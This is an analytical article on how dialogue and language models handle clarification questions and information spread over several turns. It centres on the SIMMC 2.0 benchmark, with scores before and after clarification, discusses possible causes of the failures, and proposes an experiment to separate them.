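In one SIMMC 2.0 conversation, a customer asks "What size is that sweater anyways?" The assistant replies "The black one?", and she says "Yes exactly". Her answer doesn't describe any object, so to identify the sweater a model has to take "sweater" from her question and "black" from the assistant's. Such exchanges make up a small part of the test, so the overall score barely reflects how models handle them. In 2023, Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues therefore scored the turns before and after each clarification question separately. The official GPT-2 baseline scored a fifth lower after the question than before it, while three stronger models improved.

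### Extracting the turns

The dataset's annotations mark which user turns are ambiguous. After such a turn, the assistant makes a clarification request (CR), such as "Which one do you mean?" The team labelled the ambiguous turn Before-CR and the user's next turn After-CR. They used the public test split because the organisers haven't released the answers to the hidden one.

About 10% of the assistant's turns are clarification requests. In the 2022 paper by Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues, 1,904 of the 8,609 user turns in this split have a label for whether the assistant should ask for clarification, and 49.4% of those labels are "yes", which implies about 940 requests. Kottur and colleagues give a lower rate for the dataset, one turn in 14, but don't explain how they counted. If the baseline had done as well after these requests as before them, its overall score would have risen by only a point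 or two.

The customer normally means the same object before and after the clarification question. In the dress example from Hemanthage and colleagues, the customer asks about reviews, the assistant asks which dress she means, and she says "The grey one on the hanging rack". The correct answer is object 36 both times. The two turns therefore have the same shop, stock and target, and differ only in the conversation.

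The assistant had offered only one grey dress, so a person in its place might not have needed to ask. The label "ambiguous" comes with the simulated dialogue and doesn't guarantee that a person would be confused.

The models also receive the clarification requests already in the dataset, so the study tests whether a model understands the reply to a question, not whether it would have asked one. An assistant that guesses wrongly instead of asking has to understand a correction. *Repairs in a Block World*, by Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, studies that situation with a dataset in which the user corrects a misunderstood instruction for moving blocks.

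### Scoring turns that are supposed to be unanswerable

Kottur and colleagues meant to exclude Before-CR turns from the benchmark's score because they considered them too vague. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues scored these turns anyway because they needed a baseline.

In 2022, the LXMERT model that Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues entered in the competition scored 60.89 on turns that led to a clarification question and 59.24 on the other labelled turns, which were supposed to be clear enough. These earlier results gave them a reason to doubt that the first group was harder. If those turns really lacked the necessary information, the model should have scored much lower on them.

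A high Before-CR score isn't clear evidence of understanding. The earlier conversation may have identified the object, as it did with the grey dress, or the model may have relied on a cue unrelated to the customer's description, such as which objects the assistant had just mentioned.

### Four models and the relative delta

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues chose four models whose code and weights were public. Two were GPT-2 models, the baseline, which outputs scene IDs, and a competition entry that used global object tokens and became SimpleMTOD. The other two were their own LXMERT model, which uses both text and images, and Lee and colleagues' winning BART system.

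This choice left out the entry with the highest coreference score on the hidden test set (78.3) because its developers had not released it, according to Kottur and colleagues.

The team measured the effect of a clarification exchange by the change in object F1 as a share of the score before it, which they call the relative delta:

relative delta = (After-CR score − Before-CR score) / Before-CR score

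For the baseline, this is (29.1 − 36.4) / 36.4 = −7.3 / 36.4, or −20.1%.

| Model | All turns | Before-CR | After-CR | Change in points | Relative delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 34.3 | 36.4 | 29.1 | −7.3 | −20.1% |
| GPT-2 with global tokens | 67.8 | 64.8 | 67.7 | +2.9 | +4.4% |
| LXMERT | 68.6 | 65.7 | 69.2 | +3.5 | +5.4% |
| BART | 74.0 | 66.9 | 74.3 | +7.4 | +11.1% |

Each score has a standard deviation of about one point. If the errors on the two slices are independent, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The baseline's fall and BART's rise are about five times that, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two gains are less certain because they are only two to two and a half times the standard deviation.

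The paper's results table gives the baseline an overall score of 34.3, but the description of the model repeats the 36.6 that the benchmark's designers reported. The team warns that its scores may differ from the original ones by a few decimals, which is too little to explain the 2.3-point gap. Excluding Before-CR turns, as the designers intended, wouldn't explain it either, because the baseline scored above 34.3 on those turns and removing them should lower its average.

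The discrepancy affects the team's remark that the baseline did surprisingly well before clarification, because the baseline's Before-CR score of 36.4 is two points above the first average but level with the second. The fall to 29.1 does not depend on which average is right.

A relative delta can also mislead because a low starting score makes any gain look larger. A model that rose from 20 to 30 would get +50%, and one that rose from 80 to 88 only +10%. An alternative measure is the share of the remaining distance to 100 that each model covered. BART covered 22%, LXMERT 10% and GPT-2 with global tokens 8%, so the three models rank in the same order on both measures.

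After clarification, however, all three stronger models scored within a point of their averages over all turns. BART's delta is the largest because its score on the ambiguous turns was 7.1 points below its average, compared with about three points for the other two. BART led LXMERT by 5.4 points overall. Its lead was only 1.2 points before clarification and 5.1 points after it, so clarification returned the lead to about its usual size.

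The comparison with all turns isn't entirely fair, since the slices differ in difficulty. In the clarification exchanges, an average of 5.41 objects match the type the customer wants, such as a jacket, compared with 3.10 across all turns. For colour, the averages are 4.53 and 2.58. A model that returns to its usual score despite having more matching objects to choose from would be doing better than the table suggests.

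But the lower average may partly reflect turns that have no target. Santorum Varela found that about half of the turns in this split refer to no object. If the team counted zero candidates for those turns, the average for the rest would be about 6.2, and the clarification exchanges would have no more candidates than other turns about objects. The before-and-after comparison largely avoids this problem because the target stays the same.

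### Properties, history and positions

The team then divided the exchanges by the kind of information that settles which object the customer means.

| Type | What the keywords cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual property | Colour, garment or furniture type, style, brand, state | "The red jacket hanging" |
| Dialogue history | Phrases such as "in my cart" and "you mentioned" | "The one you recommended" |
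| Spatial relation | Words such as "left", "top", "next to" and "farthest" | "The left shirt, next to the central rack" |

The researchers first tagged exchanges in the development set by hand to make the keyword lists. A program then searched for these keywords in both the assistant's question and the customer's reply, because the keyword is sometimes in the question, as in "The black one?" One exchange can have several tags, so "The green dress on the right" counts as both a property and a spatial relation. The researchers checked the method manually.

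These are the object F1 scores before and after clarification for each type.

| Model | Individual property | Dialogue history | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 35.4 → 27.4 | 47.6 → 43.7 | 32.9 → 25.0 |
| GPT-2 with global tokens | 65.0 → 68.0 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 62.4 → 63.7 |
| LXMERT | 65.1 → 69.3 | 81.7 → 84.6 | 62.7 → 65.0 |
| BART | 68.0 → 75.7 | 67.2 → 75.7 | 66.5 → 72.6 |

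The corresponding relative deltas are as follows.

| Model | Individual property | Dialogue history | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | −22.7% | −8.2% | −24.1% |
| GPT-2 with global tokens | +4.6% | +0.4% | +2.1% |
| LXMERT | +6.4% | +3.5% | +3.7% |
| BART | +11.3% | +12.6% | +9.1% |

The property tag is broad. Since "jacket" is one of its keywords, the question "which jacket specifically are you curious about?" gets the tag, although the word doesn't distinguish one jacket from another. All four exchanges printed in the paper have this tag. The tag probably covers most of the data, which would explain why the scores in this column are within two points of the scores for all clarification exchanges.

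Every model scored lowest on exchanges with a spatial relation. BART did best, with 72.6 after clarification, which Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues attribute to its information about where objects are. Lee and colleagues give the model the corners of each object's box as fractions of the image, measured from the centre. For example, if the image is 1,000 pixels wide and 500 high and a jacket's box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 300), the model receives −0.4, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 for the corners, plus 0.04 for the share of the image that the box fills. The first and third values are horizontal, and both are negative, so the jacket is in the left half.

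LXMERT receives boxes too, but apparently makes little use of them. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues removed them from an earlier version, its score stayed at 60.83. The GPT-2 model with global tokens received no positions, according to Hemanthage and colleagues, yet it scored 63.7 on these exchanges after clarification, 1.3 points below LXMERT. A model can often succeed without understanding the spatial part of the reply. If a shop has only one green dress, a model can identify it from "the green dress on the right" even if it ignores "on the right".

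BART's score is therefore weak evidence that it understands positions. It beats LXMERT by 7.6 points on spatial exchanges and by 6.4 on exchanges about properties, so most of its spatial lead could come from better recognition of colours and garments. Lee and colleagues say that their model doesn't fully capture where objects are, such as on a table or in a closet.

BART scored 75.7 after clarification on exchanges that rely on dialogue history, behind LXMERT (84.6) and the GPT-2 model with global tokens (82.1). Its relative delta of +12.6% was still the highest in the study, because it started from 67.2 while the other two started from 81.7. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues suggest that those two models may not have needed the clarification in these cases.

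There are fewer exchanges of this type, and the standard deviations are three to four points. BART's 14.5-point deficit before clarification is therefore more reliable than its smaller deficits afterwards.

The team thinks training BART on visual and relational information may have weakened its earlier language abilities. They did not test this, and the training also includes tracking the dialogue state and writing replies, which are mainly language tasks.

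A simpler possibility is that BART receives too little of the conversation. Lee and colleagues cut the history to the last two exchanges. In one dialogue in the 2023 paper, a customer asks the assistant to put a black jacket in her cart, then discusses coats and dresses. When the assistant later asks which jacket she means, she answers "That black one that I had you put in my cart". She made that request seven turns earlier, so BART's input no longer contains it. Many SIMMC dialogues are too short for such a gap, so this can be only part of the explanation.

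### Training a model to predict attributes

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues attribute BART's large gain mainly to an extra training objective, which makes the model predict each object's attributes. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation together with an entry for every object in the scene, and produces a list of numbers to represent each object.
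2. One small classifier uses those numbers to decide whether the customer means the object.
3. Other classifiers use the same numbers to predict the object's colour, type, price, customer rating and other attributes.
4. Training penalises wrong answers from all the classifiers and adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

The penalty for attributes is

L = −sum over all objects and attributes of log P(correct value)

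If the model sees a grey jacket and gives "grey" a probability of 0.25 and "jacket" 0.5, the penalty for these two attributes is 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08. Raising the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95 reduces it to 0.16, but the model can only do this if it represents colour and type in a form that the classifiers can use. Lee and colleagues gave this objective a small weight compared with the main tasks. They tried 0.1 and 0.3 and saw no general benefit from the larger value.

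This training should help in a clarification exchange. Suppose a shop has five jackets, two of them red, and a red dress. The customer first asks about "that jacket" and then says "the red one on the left". A model that can use type and colour separately can combine "jacket" from the first turn with "red" from the second. That leaves two jackets, which "on the left" can distinguish. The 2023 paper calls representations disentangled when each attribute is available separately.

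The objective improves BART's overall score, since a smaller version scored 13 points lower without it. Lee and colleagues also removed a second extra objective, in which the model predicts whether the customer refers to any object. Removing only that one lowered the score by about two points, and removing both lowered it by about 20.

These experiments don't show that attribute prediction helps with clarification in particular, because Lee and colleagues scored all turns together. BART scored almost the same after clarification as it did overall, so attribute prediction may simply make it better at recognising objects in general. Retraining BART without attribute prediction and scoring it on both slices would help to check this, but Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues tested only finished models.

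Those models also differ in many other ways. The large version of BART has about 400 million parameters, compared with 117 million for the GPT-2 baseline, and it receives brands and prices as well as locations. BART and LXMERT judge each object separately, whereas the two GPT-2 models write their answers as text. LXMERT may also have had global object tokens. The 2023 paper doesn't mention them, but LXMERT's score of 68.6 is close to the 68.53 that Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues had reported with these tokens and far above the 60.83 they had reported with scene IDs.

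The two GPT-2 models are the most comparable. Both write out object symbols and learn several of the benchmark's tasks together, but the one that uses scene IDs lost 7.3 points after clarification, while the one that uses global tokens gained 2.9. Neither has the attribute objective, so a model doesn't need it to benefit from a clarification exchange. A symbol with a stable meaning may be enough, although differences in training could also have contributed.

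### Why the baseline is different

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues "suspect" that the baseline exploits patterns in the wording and the IDs of objects mentioned earlier. They think its score falls after clarification because it then has to carry information between turns and connect it to the right object.

The results by type fit this suspicion. The baseline lost about eight points on exchanges that mention a property or a spatial relation. Its input contains no colours or positions, so it has nothing to compare with a reply such as "the green one on the right". It lost only 3.9 points, which is within the margin of error, on exchanges that rely on dialogue history, where the right ID is more likely to be in its input already.

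But the team did not remove the wording or the IDs and then score the two slices again. A simple first check would be to score both slices using the rule that repeats the objects in the assistant's last turn. If the rule also did much worse after clarification, the baseline's dependence on recent IDs would be a more convincing explanation, but if it did equally well on both slices, the cause would have to be something else.

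Failure to understand the reply can't fully explain the baseline's 7.3-point drop either. The customer still means the same object, so a model that ignored the reply but still had everything it used before should score about the same. The later turn probably also disrupts a cue that worked on the earlier one. The weakness isn't specific to GPT-2, because the team's first LXMERT model also did badly after clarification questions.

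## Why do scores fall when information must be carried forward?

After a clarification question, the details that identify an object are often spread over several turns. A model may fail to combine them because its input leaves out the earlier turns, because it doesn't use them, or because its training data contained too few similar examples.

### One exchange, turn by turn

The SIMMC conversation about the black sweater starts two exchanges before the customer asks about its size.

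| Turn | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The assistant offers a jacket | A light grey jacket hangs high at the back left |
| The customer asks for something in a similar size range to another item | That item is a black sweater beside the grey jacket |
| The assistant has nothing similar | Nothing new about the sweater |
| "What size is that sweater anyways?" | She wants a size, and the object is a sweater |
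| "The black one?" | The assistant's guess is black |
| "Yes exactly" | The guess is right |

A model has to remember "sweater" and "black" to identify the object. If the shop has two black sweaters, the model also has to remember that the customer placed hers beside the grey jacket, four turns before "Yes exactly". To reply, it has to remember that she wanted a size.

Simple rules that work elsewhere in SIMMC do badly when information must be carried forward. The list of earlier object IDs covers only objects the assistant mentioned, and a clarification question such as "Which one do you mean?" may add no IDs because it doesn't refer to any particular object.

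| Rule | Answer after "Yes exactly" |
|---|---|
| Repeat the objects in the assistant's last turn | Nothing, unless the annotation lists the sweater there |
| Repeat every object the assistant has mentioned | The grey jacket, and perhaps the sweater |
| Leave the answer empty if the customer names no object | Nothing |
| Match the words of the last exchange to the scene | Every black object |

With five black objects in view, the last rule gets a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.33. The other rules probably get zero.

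### Is the information missing from the input?

The LXMERT model that Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues entered in the 2022 competition scored 57.44 on the public test split but 45.36 on turns that followed a clarification question. Its input left out everything said before the assistant's last turn. In the sweater example, the text would include the assistant's "The black one?", the customer's "Yes exactly" and a description something like "black sweater hanging", but possibly no IDs. The customer's earlier mention of a sweater is missing, so a black jacket would fit the conversation equally well, and a person with the same input would also have to guess.

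The team gives the short history as a partial explanation and suggests adding the objects mentioned two or three turns back. The short history can't be the whole explanation, because the last exchange often contains enough information. Three of the four clarification questions printed in Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' 2023 paper repeat the type of garment, as in "Which shirts are you referring to?". The replies to those three all give a colour.

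The empty ID list may have lowered scores more than the missing words did. Removing the list from every turn lowered the score of a refined version of the model by 11.9 points. The same drop would take the competition entry from 57.4 to about 45.5, almost exactly what it scored after clarification questions. We would expect this match if the list was usually empty or useless after those questions, but it may be a coincidence, since the two scores cover different turns.

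A year later, the team's LXMERT model no longer had this weakness.

| Turns | 2022 entry | 2023 version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 68.6 | +11.2 |
| Before clarification | 60.9 | 65.7 | +4.8 |
| After clarification | 45.4 | 69.2 | +23.8 |

The team may have lengthened the history, as they had proposed, but the 2023 paper doesn't state how much history the model received. Judging by the model's overall score, the team also seems to have given it global object tokens. The 2022 experiments show how much a longer list of earlier objects helped, both with and without these tokens.

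| Object F1 in 2022, all turns | Objects from the last assistant turn | Objects from all earlier assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| Scene IDs | 60.83 | 63.76 |
| Global object tokens | 68.53 | 68.94 |

If the 2023 version did use tokens, a longer list can't have contributed much to the rise of nearly 24 points on turns that follow a clarification question. With tokens, the longer list added only 0.41 points overall. About 11% of turns follow a clarification question, so even if the whole gain came from them, it would be roughly four points on those turns (0.41 / 0.11). This assumes that every turn counts equally towards the score and that the longer list did not lower scores on other turns.

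Tokens could plausibly account for much of the rest. A reply such as "The red ones on the left" helps only if the model can identify which objects are red, and the 2022 descriptions often gave the wrong colour or type. The questions before clarification contain fewer such details, which would explain why scores on them rose less. Better training settings may also have helped, as may a longer text history that the paper doesn't mention. The comparison shows that the 2022 weakness wasn't inherent in LXMERT, but it doesn't show that a longer history fixed it.

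Chiyah-Garcia (2023) wrote in a position paper that vision-and-language models "do not easily carry information across turns". The 2022 result supports this only weakly, because that model never received most of the information. The official GPT-2 baseline receives both "sweater" and "black", but has no description of the scene to compare them with.

### Is the information there but unused?

A model can also receive the whole conversation and make little use of it. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested for this by training models on normal conversations and then damaging the history at test time. The ten kinds of damage, tested on four datasets, included shuffling the turns, deleting some of them and scrambling the words inside every turn.

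They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of the recorded reply get worse. A perplexity of 30 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 30 equally likely words. The table shows results for everyday conversations (DailyDialog) and synthetic restaurant bookings (bAbI). The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words in order, here with an attention mechanism that gives it access to earlier words. The transformer is the design behind today's language models.

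| History at test time | DailyDialog, LSTM | DailyDialog, transformer | bAbI, LSTM | bAbI, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Only the last turn kept | +4.76 | +3.28 | +9.14 | +4.06 |
| Turns shuffled | +2.54 | +0.82 | +41.21 | +0.38 |
| Words scrambled in every turn | +2.82 | +0.15 | +0.25 | 0.00 |

Perplexity is averaged per word, so a small change in it can mean a large change in the probability of a whole reply. For a 20-word reply, the transformer's rise of 3.28 on DailyDialog makes the recorded reply about nine times less likely, while the rise of 0.15 makes it only 10% less likely. The transformer therefore relied on earlier turns but hardly on the order of their words. Such a model can't reliably distinguish "the black sweater beside the grey jacket" from "the grey sweater beside the black jacket".

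Sankar and colleagues conclude that models use far from all the information available to them. That is fair for word order on DailyDialog, but when scrambling the history has little effect on a model, it doesn't always mean that the model has missed something useful. If the recorded reply is "How much is it?", which suits almost any conversation in a shop, scrambling would hardly affect a perfect model either. In one of the paper's examples, the LSTM gives this reply to a customer looking for a silk coat, whether or not the words are scrambled.

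A large effect from shuffling turns is also ambiguous. The LSTM's jump of 41 on bAbI could mean that it follows the course of a booking closely, or only that shuffled turns look unlike its training data. The transformer predicted the unaltered bookings equally well without depending on turn order. These networks were also small, with two layers and no general language training, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

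### One instruction, several messages

For language models, the best evidence comes from comparing the same task given in one message and in several. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split existing test questions into short pieces they call shards. One question asks how much profit Josh made on a house he bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000, which raised its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks about Josh's profit, then gives the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value one message at a time.

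Another language model simulated the user, choosing which piece of the instruction to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The team ran 15 models on six tasks, with ten attempts per instruction, producing more than 200,000 conversations. They also gave the models all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list, to check whether splitting the instruction had lost information. GPT-4.1's scores were typical.

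| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| API calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, the list version kept 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the 39% drop in conversation. Missing information can't explain the drop either, since every piece is in the conversation by the end. The scoring favoured the conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point. The fall from 90% to 65% given in the paper's introduction is a 28% loss, which doesn't match the averages in its results.

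The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues compared each model's better and worse attempts at the same instruction. When the instruction was split across turns, scores at the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model often solved a split instruction on one attempt and failed it on the next.

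One likely cause is that models answer too soon. In the code and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. An early answer to the question about Josh has to assume a sale price, and the model may keep that assumption after the user supplies the real figure. The comparison doesn't prove that answering early lowers scores, because the instructions that invite early guesses may differ in other ways. But the models' answers also grew longer with each attempt, which suggests they were adding to old answers instead of starting again.

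Repeating the information helped only partly. In one test, the user ended the conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing every piece of information again. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but this was 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when the same list was the only message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

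### Newer models and their own replies

The problem persists in models from 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the test on 627 instructions with five models, this time scoring only the final answer. All five did worse in conversation, losing between 13.7 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B). The change in procedure may explain much of why these losses look smaller than the earlier ones. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which lost about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second. Within the rerun, however, GPT-5.6 Luna lost less than GPT-4o.

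Li and colleagues also tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. In finished conversations, they replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the conversation.

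The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. Scores on API calls rose by 22.3 points, while scores on code fell by 13.3, probably because the deleted replies contained useful drafts. In SIMMC, deleting replies in the same way would remove the question "The black one?" and leave the customer's answer, "Yes exactly", without the question it refers to.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overestimates how often a single reply caused the bad result, because they tried about six replacements per conversation, and a conversation chosen for its bad result will sometimes go better on a second run anyway. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

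*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the drop in scores to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and reduces the drop with a second component that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. This explanation fits the improvement from repeating all the information, but it doesn't account for the 14 points that GPT-4o still lost when the final message was completely explicit.

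*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separates two causes of lower scores in systems that search documents before answering. Some systems lose accuracy as soon as the question is reworded as a series of clues. Others find the right evidence but then fail to use it across turns. The loss isn't inevitable, since at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

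Falling scores are harder to interpret in natural conversations. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Nobody tested the follow-up questions in a self-contained form, so the score may have fallen only because they were harder.

### Are such turns too rare in training?

SIMMC's training set has about 7,300 dialogues with five exchanges each. If 10% of the assistant's turns are clarification requests, the training set contains about 3,800 of them. Because this is a small share, a model can do well in training while handling these turns badly. But some models can learn from that many examples, since three of the four in the 2023 study improved after clarification. Rarity alone therefore can't explain why the baseline got worse.

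A shortage of training examples could explain why models fail on unusual forms of clarification. Replies like "Yes exactly", which don't describe the object, may be much less common in the training data than replies like "The red one". Neither of Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' SIMMC studies varied the number of clarification exchanges in training, so they don't show whether a shortage causes these failures.

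In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on school mathematics problems split across turns. The model kept a short summary and updated it after each message instead of rereading the growing conversation. In a shopping dialogue, such a summary might read "wants the size of the black sweater beside the grey jacket". The training improved accuracy in conversation, and the improvement carried over to harder mathematics and to questions about long documents.

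The trained models also beat models that worked from the full history, even when both received the full history in the test. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that a model learns more from learning to summarise than from seeing full conversations. If so, scores fall partly because multi-turn examples are scarce and partly because of how models learn from them.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) used each model's own behaviour on complete instructions to teach it to answer instructions split across turns, and trained it to hold back its answer until the user had finished. Based on results from five models, the paper describes this kind of failure as "largely closeable". Since the correct answers came from the models themselves, the training must have changed how they behave in a conversation rather than taught them how to solve the problems. Even if training remedies the failure, that doesn't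 prove a lack of examples caused it.

### When the user corrects a mistake

When a user corrects a misunderstanding, linguists call the correction a third position repair because it comes third, after the user's request and the mistaken response. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues collected such repairs for *Repairs in a Block World*, using blocks that are easy to mistake for one another.

Suppose the user asks for the red block near the edge, the robot picks one up, and the user says "no, the one behind it". The robot has to combine "red" and "near the edge" from the request with the position of the block it wrongly chose. If it repeated the most recent object, it would choose the block the user just rejected. Corrections are therefore a better test for copying than questions like "The black one?", where the latest object mentioned may well be the right one.

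Chiyah-Garcia's thesis, *Learning to handle miscommunication in multi-modal conversational AI*, connects this dataset to the SIMMC work. It proposes training on interactive settings so that a model learns to handle both the instruction and the later correction.

### Shortcuts or a different weakness?

These failures don't all have the same cause. The 2022 LXMERT model had trouble with "Yes exactly" because its input didn't contain the answer, not because it used a shortcut. The GPT-2 baseline is more likely to be using one. It may rely on recently mentioned IDs, which would work on many ordinary turns but fail when a clarification question supplies no ID.

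Answering at once also resembles a shortcut in language models. It works on benchmarks where the first message contains the whole task and fails when the user has more to add. But this doesn't explain everything Laban and colleagues found. GPT-4o still did worse after the whole task was restated with a warning that its earlier answers were wrong. It could solve the same tasks from the same list in a fresh conversation, so it wasn't depending on a cue that had disappeared. It seems instead to have had trouble abandoning an earlier attempt, which even a benchmark without misleading patterns could expose.

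### An experiment to separate the explanations

A cleaner test than the existing SIMMC comparisons would use one model and the same clarification exchanges throughout. It would always supply the clarification question and the customer's reply, and would supply or withhold three other inputs independently:

- the words of the turns before the clarification question;
- the list of object IDs the assistant mentioned earlier;
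- the descriptions of the objects in the scene.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each test turn. The answer options would keep their ID numbers in every version, but the researchers would renumber the objects at random in each dialogue. They would also hide each input at random during training, so the model would be used to incomplete inputs.

Two comparisons would make the scores easier to interpret. In the first, people would answer the same eight versions, which would show when the input contains the answer. The second would add a version that replaces the short reply with a complete one, such as "the black sweater beside the light grey jacket", as Laban and colleagues did when they put all their pieces into one message.

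| Cause of the failure | Expected result after clarification |
|---|---|
| The input lacks the information | With the scene supplied, adding the earlier words brings the model close to people's scores |
| The model ignores the information | Adding the earlier words helps people but not the model, while a complete reply helps both |
| The model copies earlier IDs | The score depends on whether the list contains the right object, even when the words and scene identify it |
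| Training has too few examples | The score rises with the share of clarification exchanges in training |

The last row needs several training runs that use the same total amount of data but vary the share of turns in clarification exchanges, for example 2%, 10% and 30%. If scores varied as little as they did in the 2023 study, the experiment could detect differences of three points or more.
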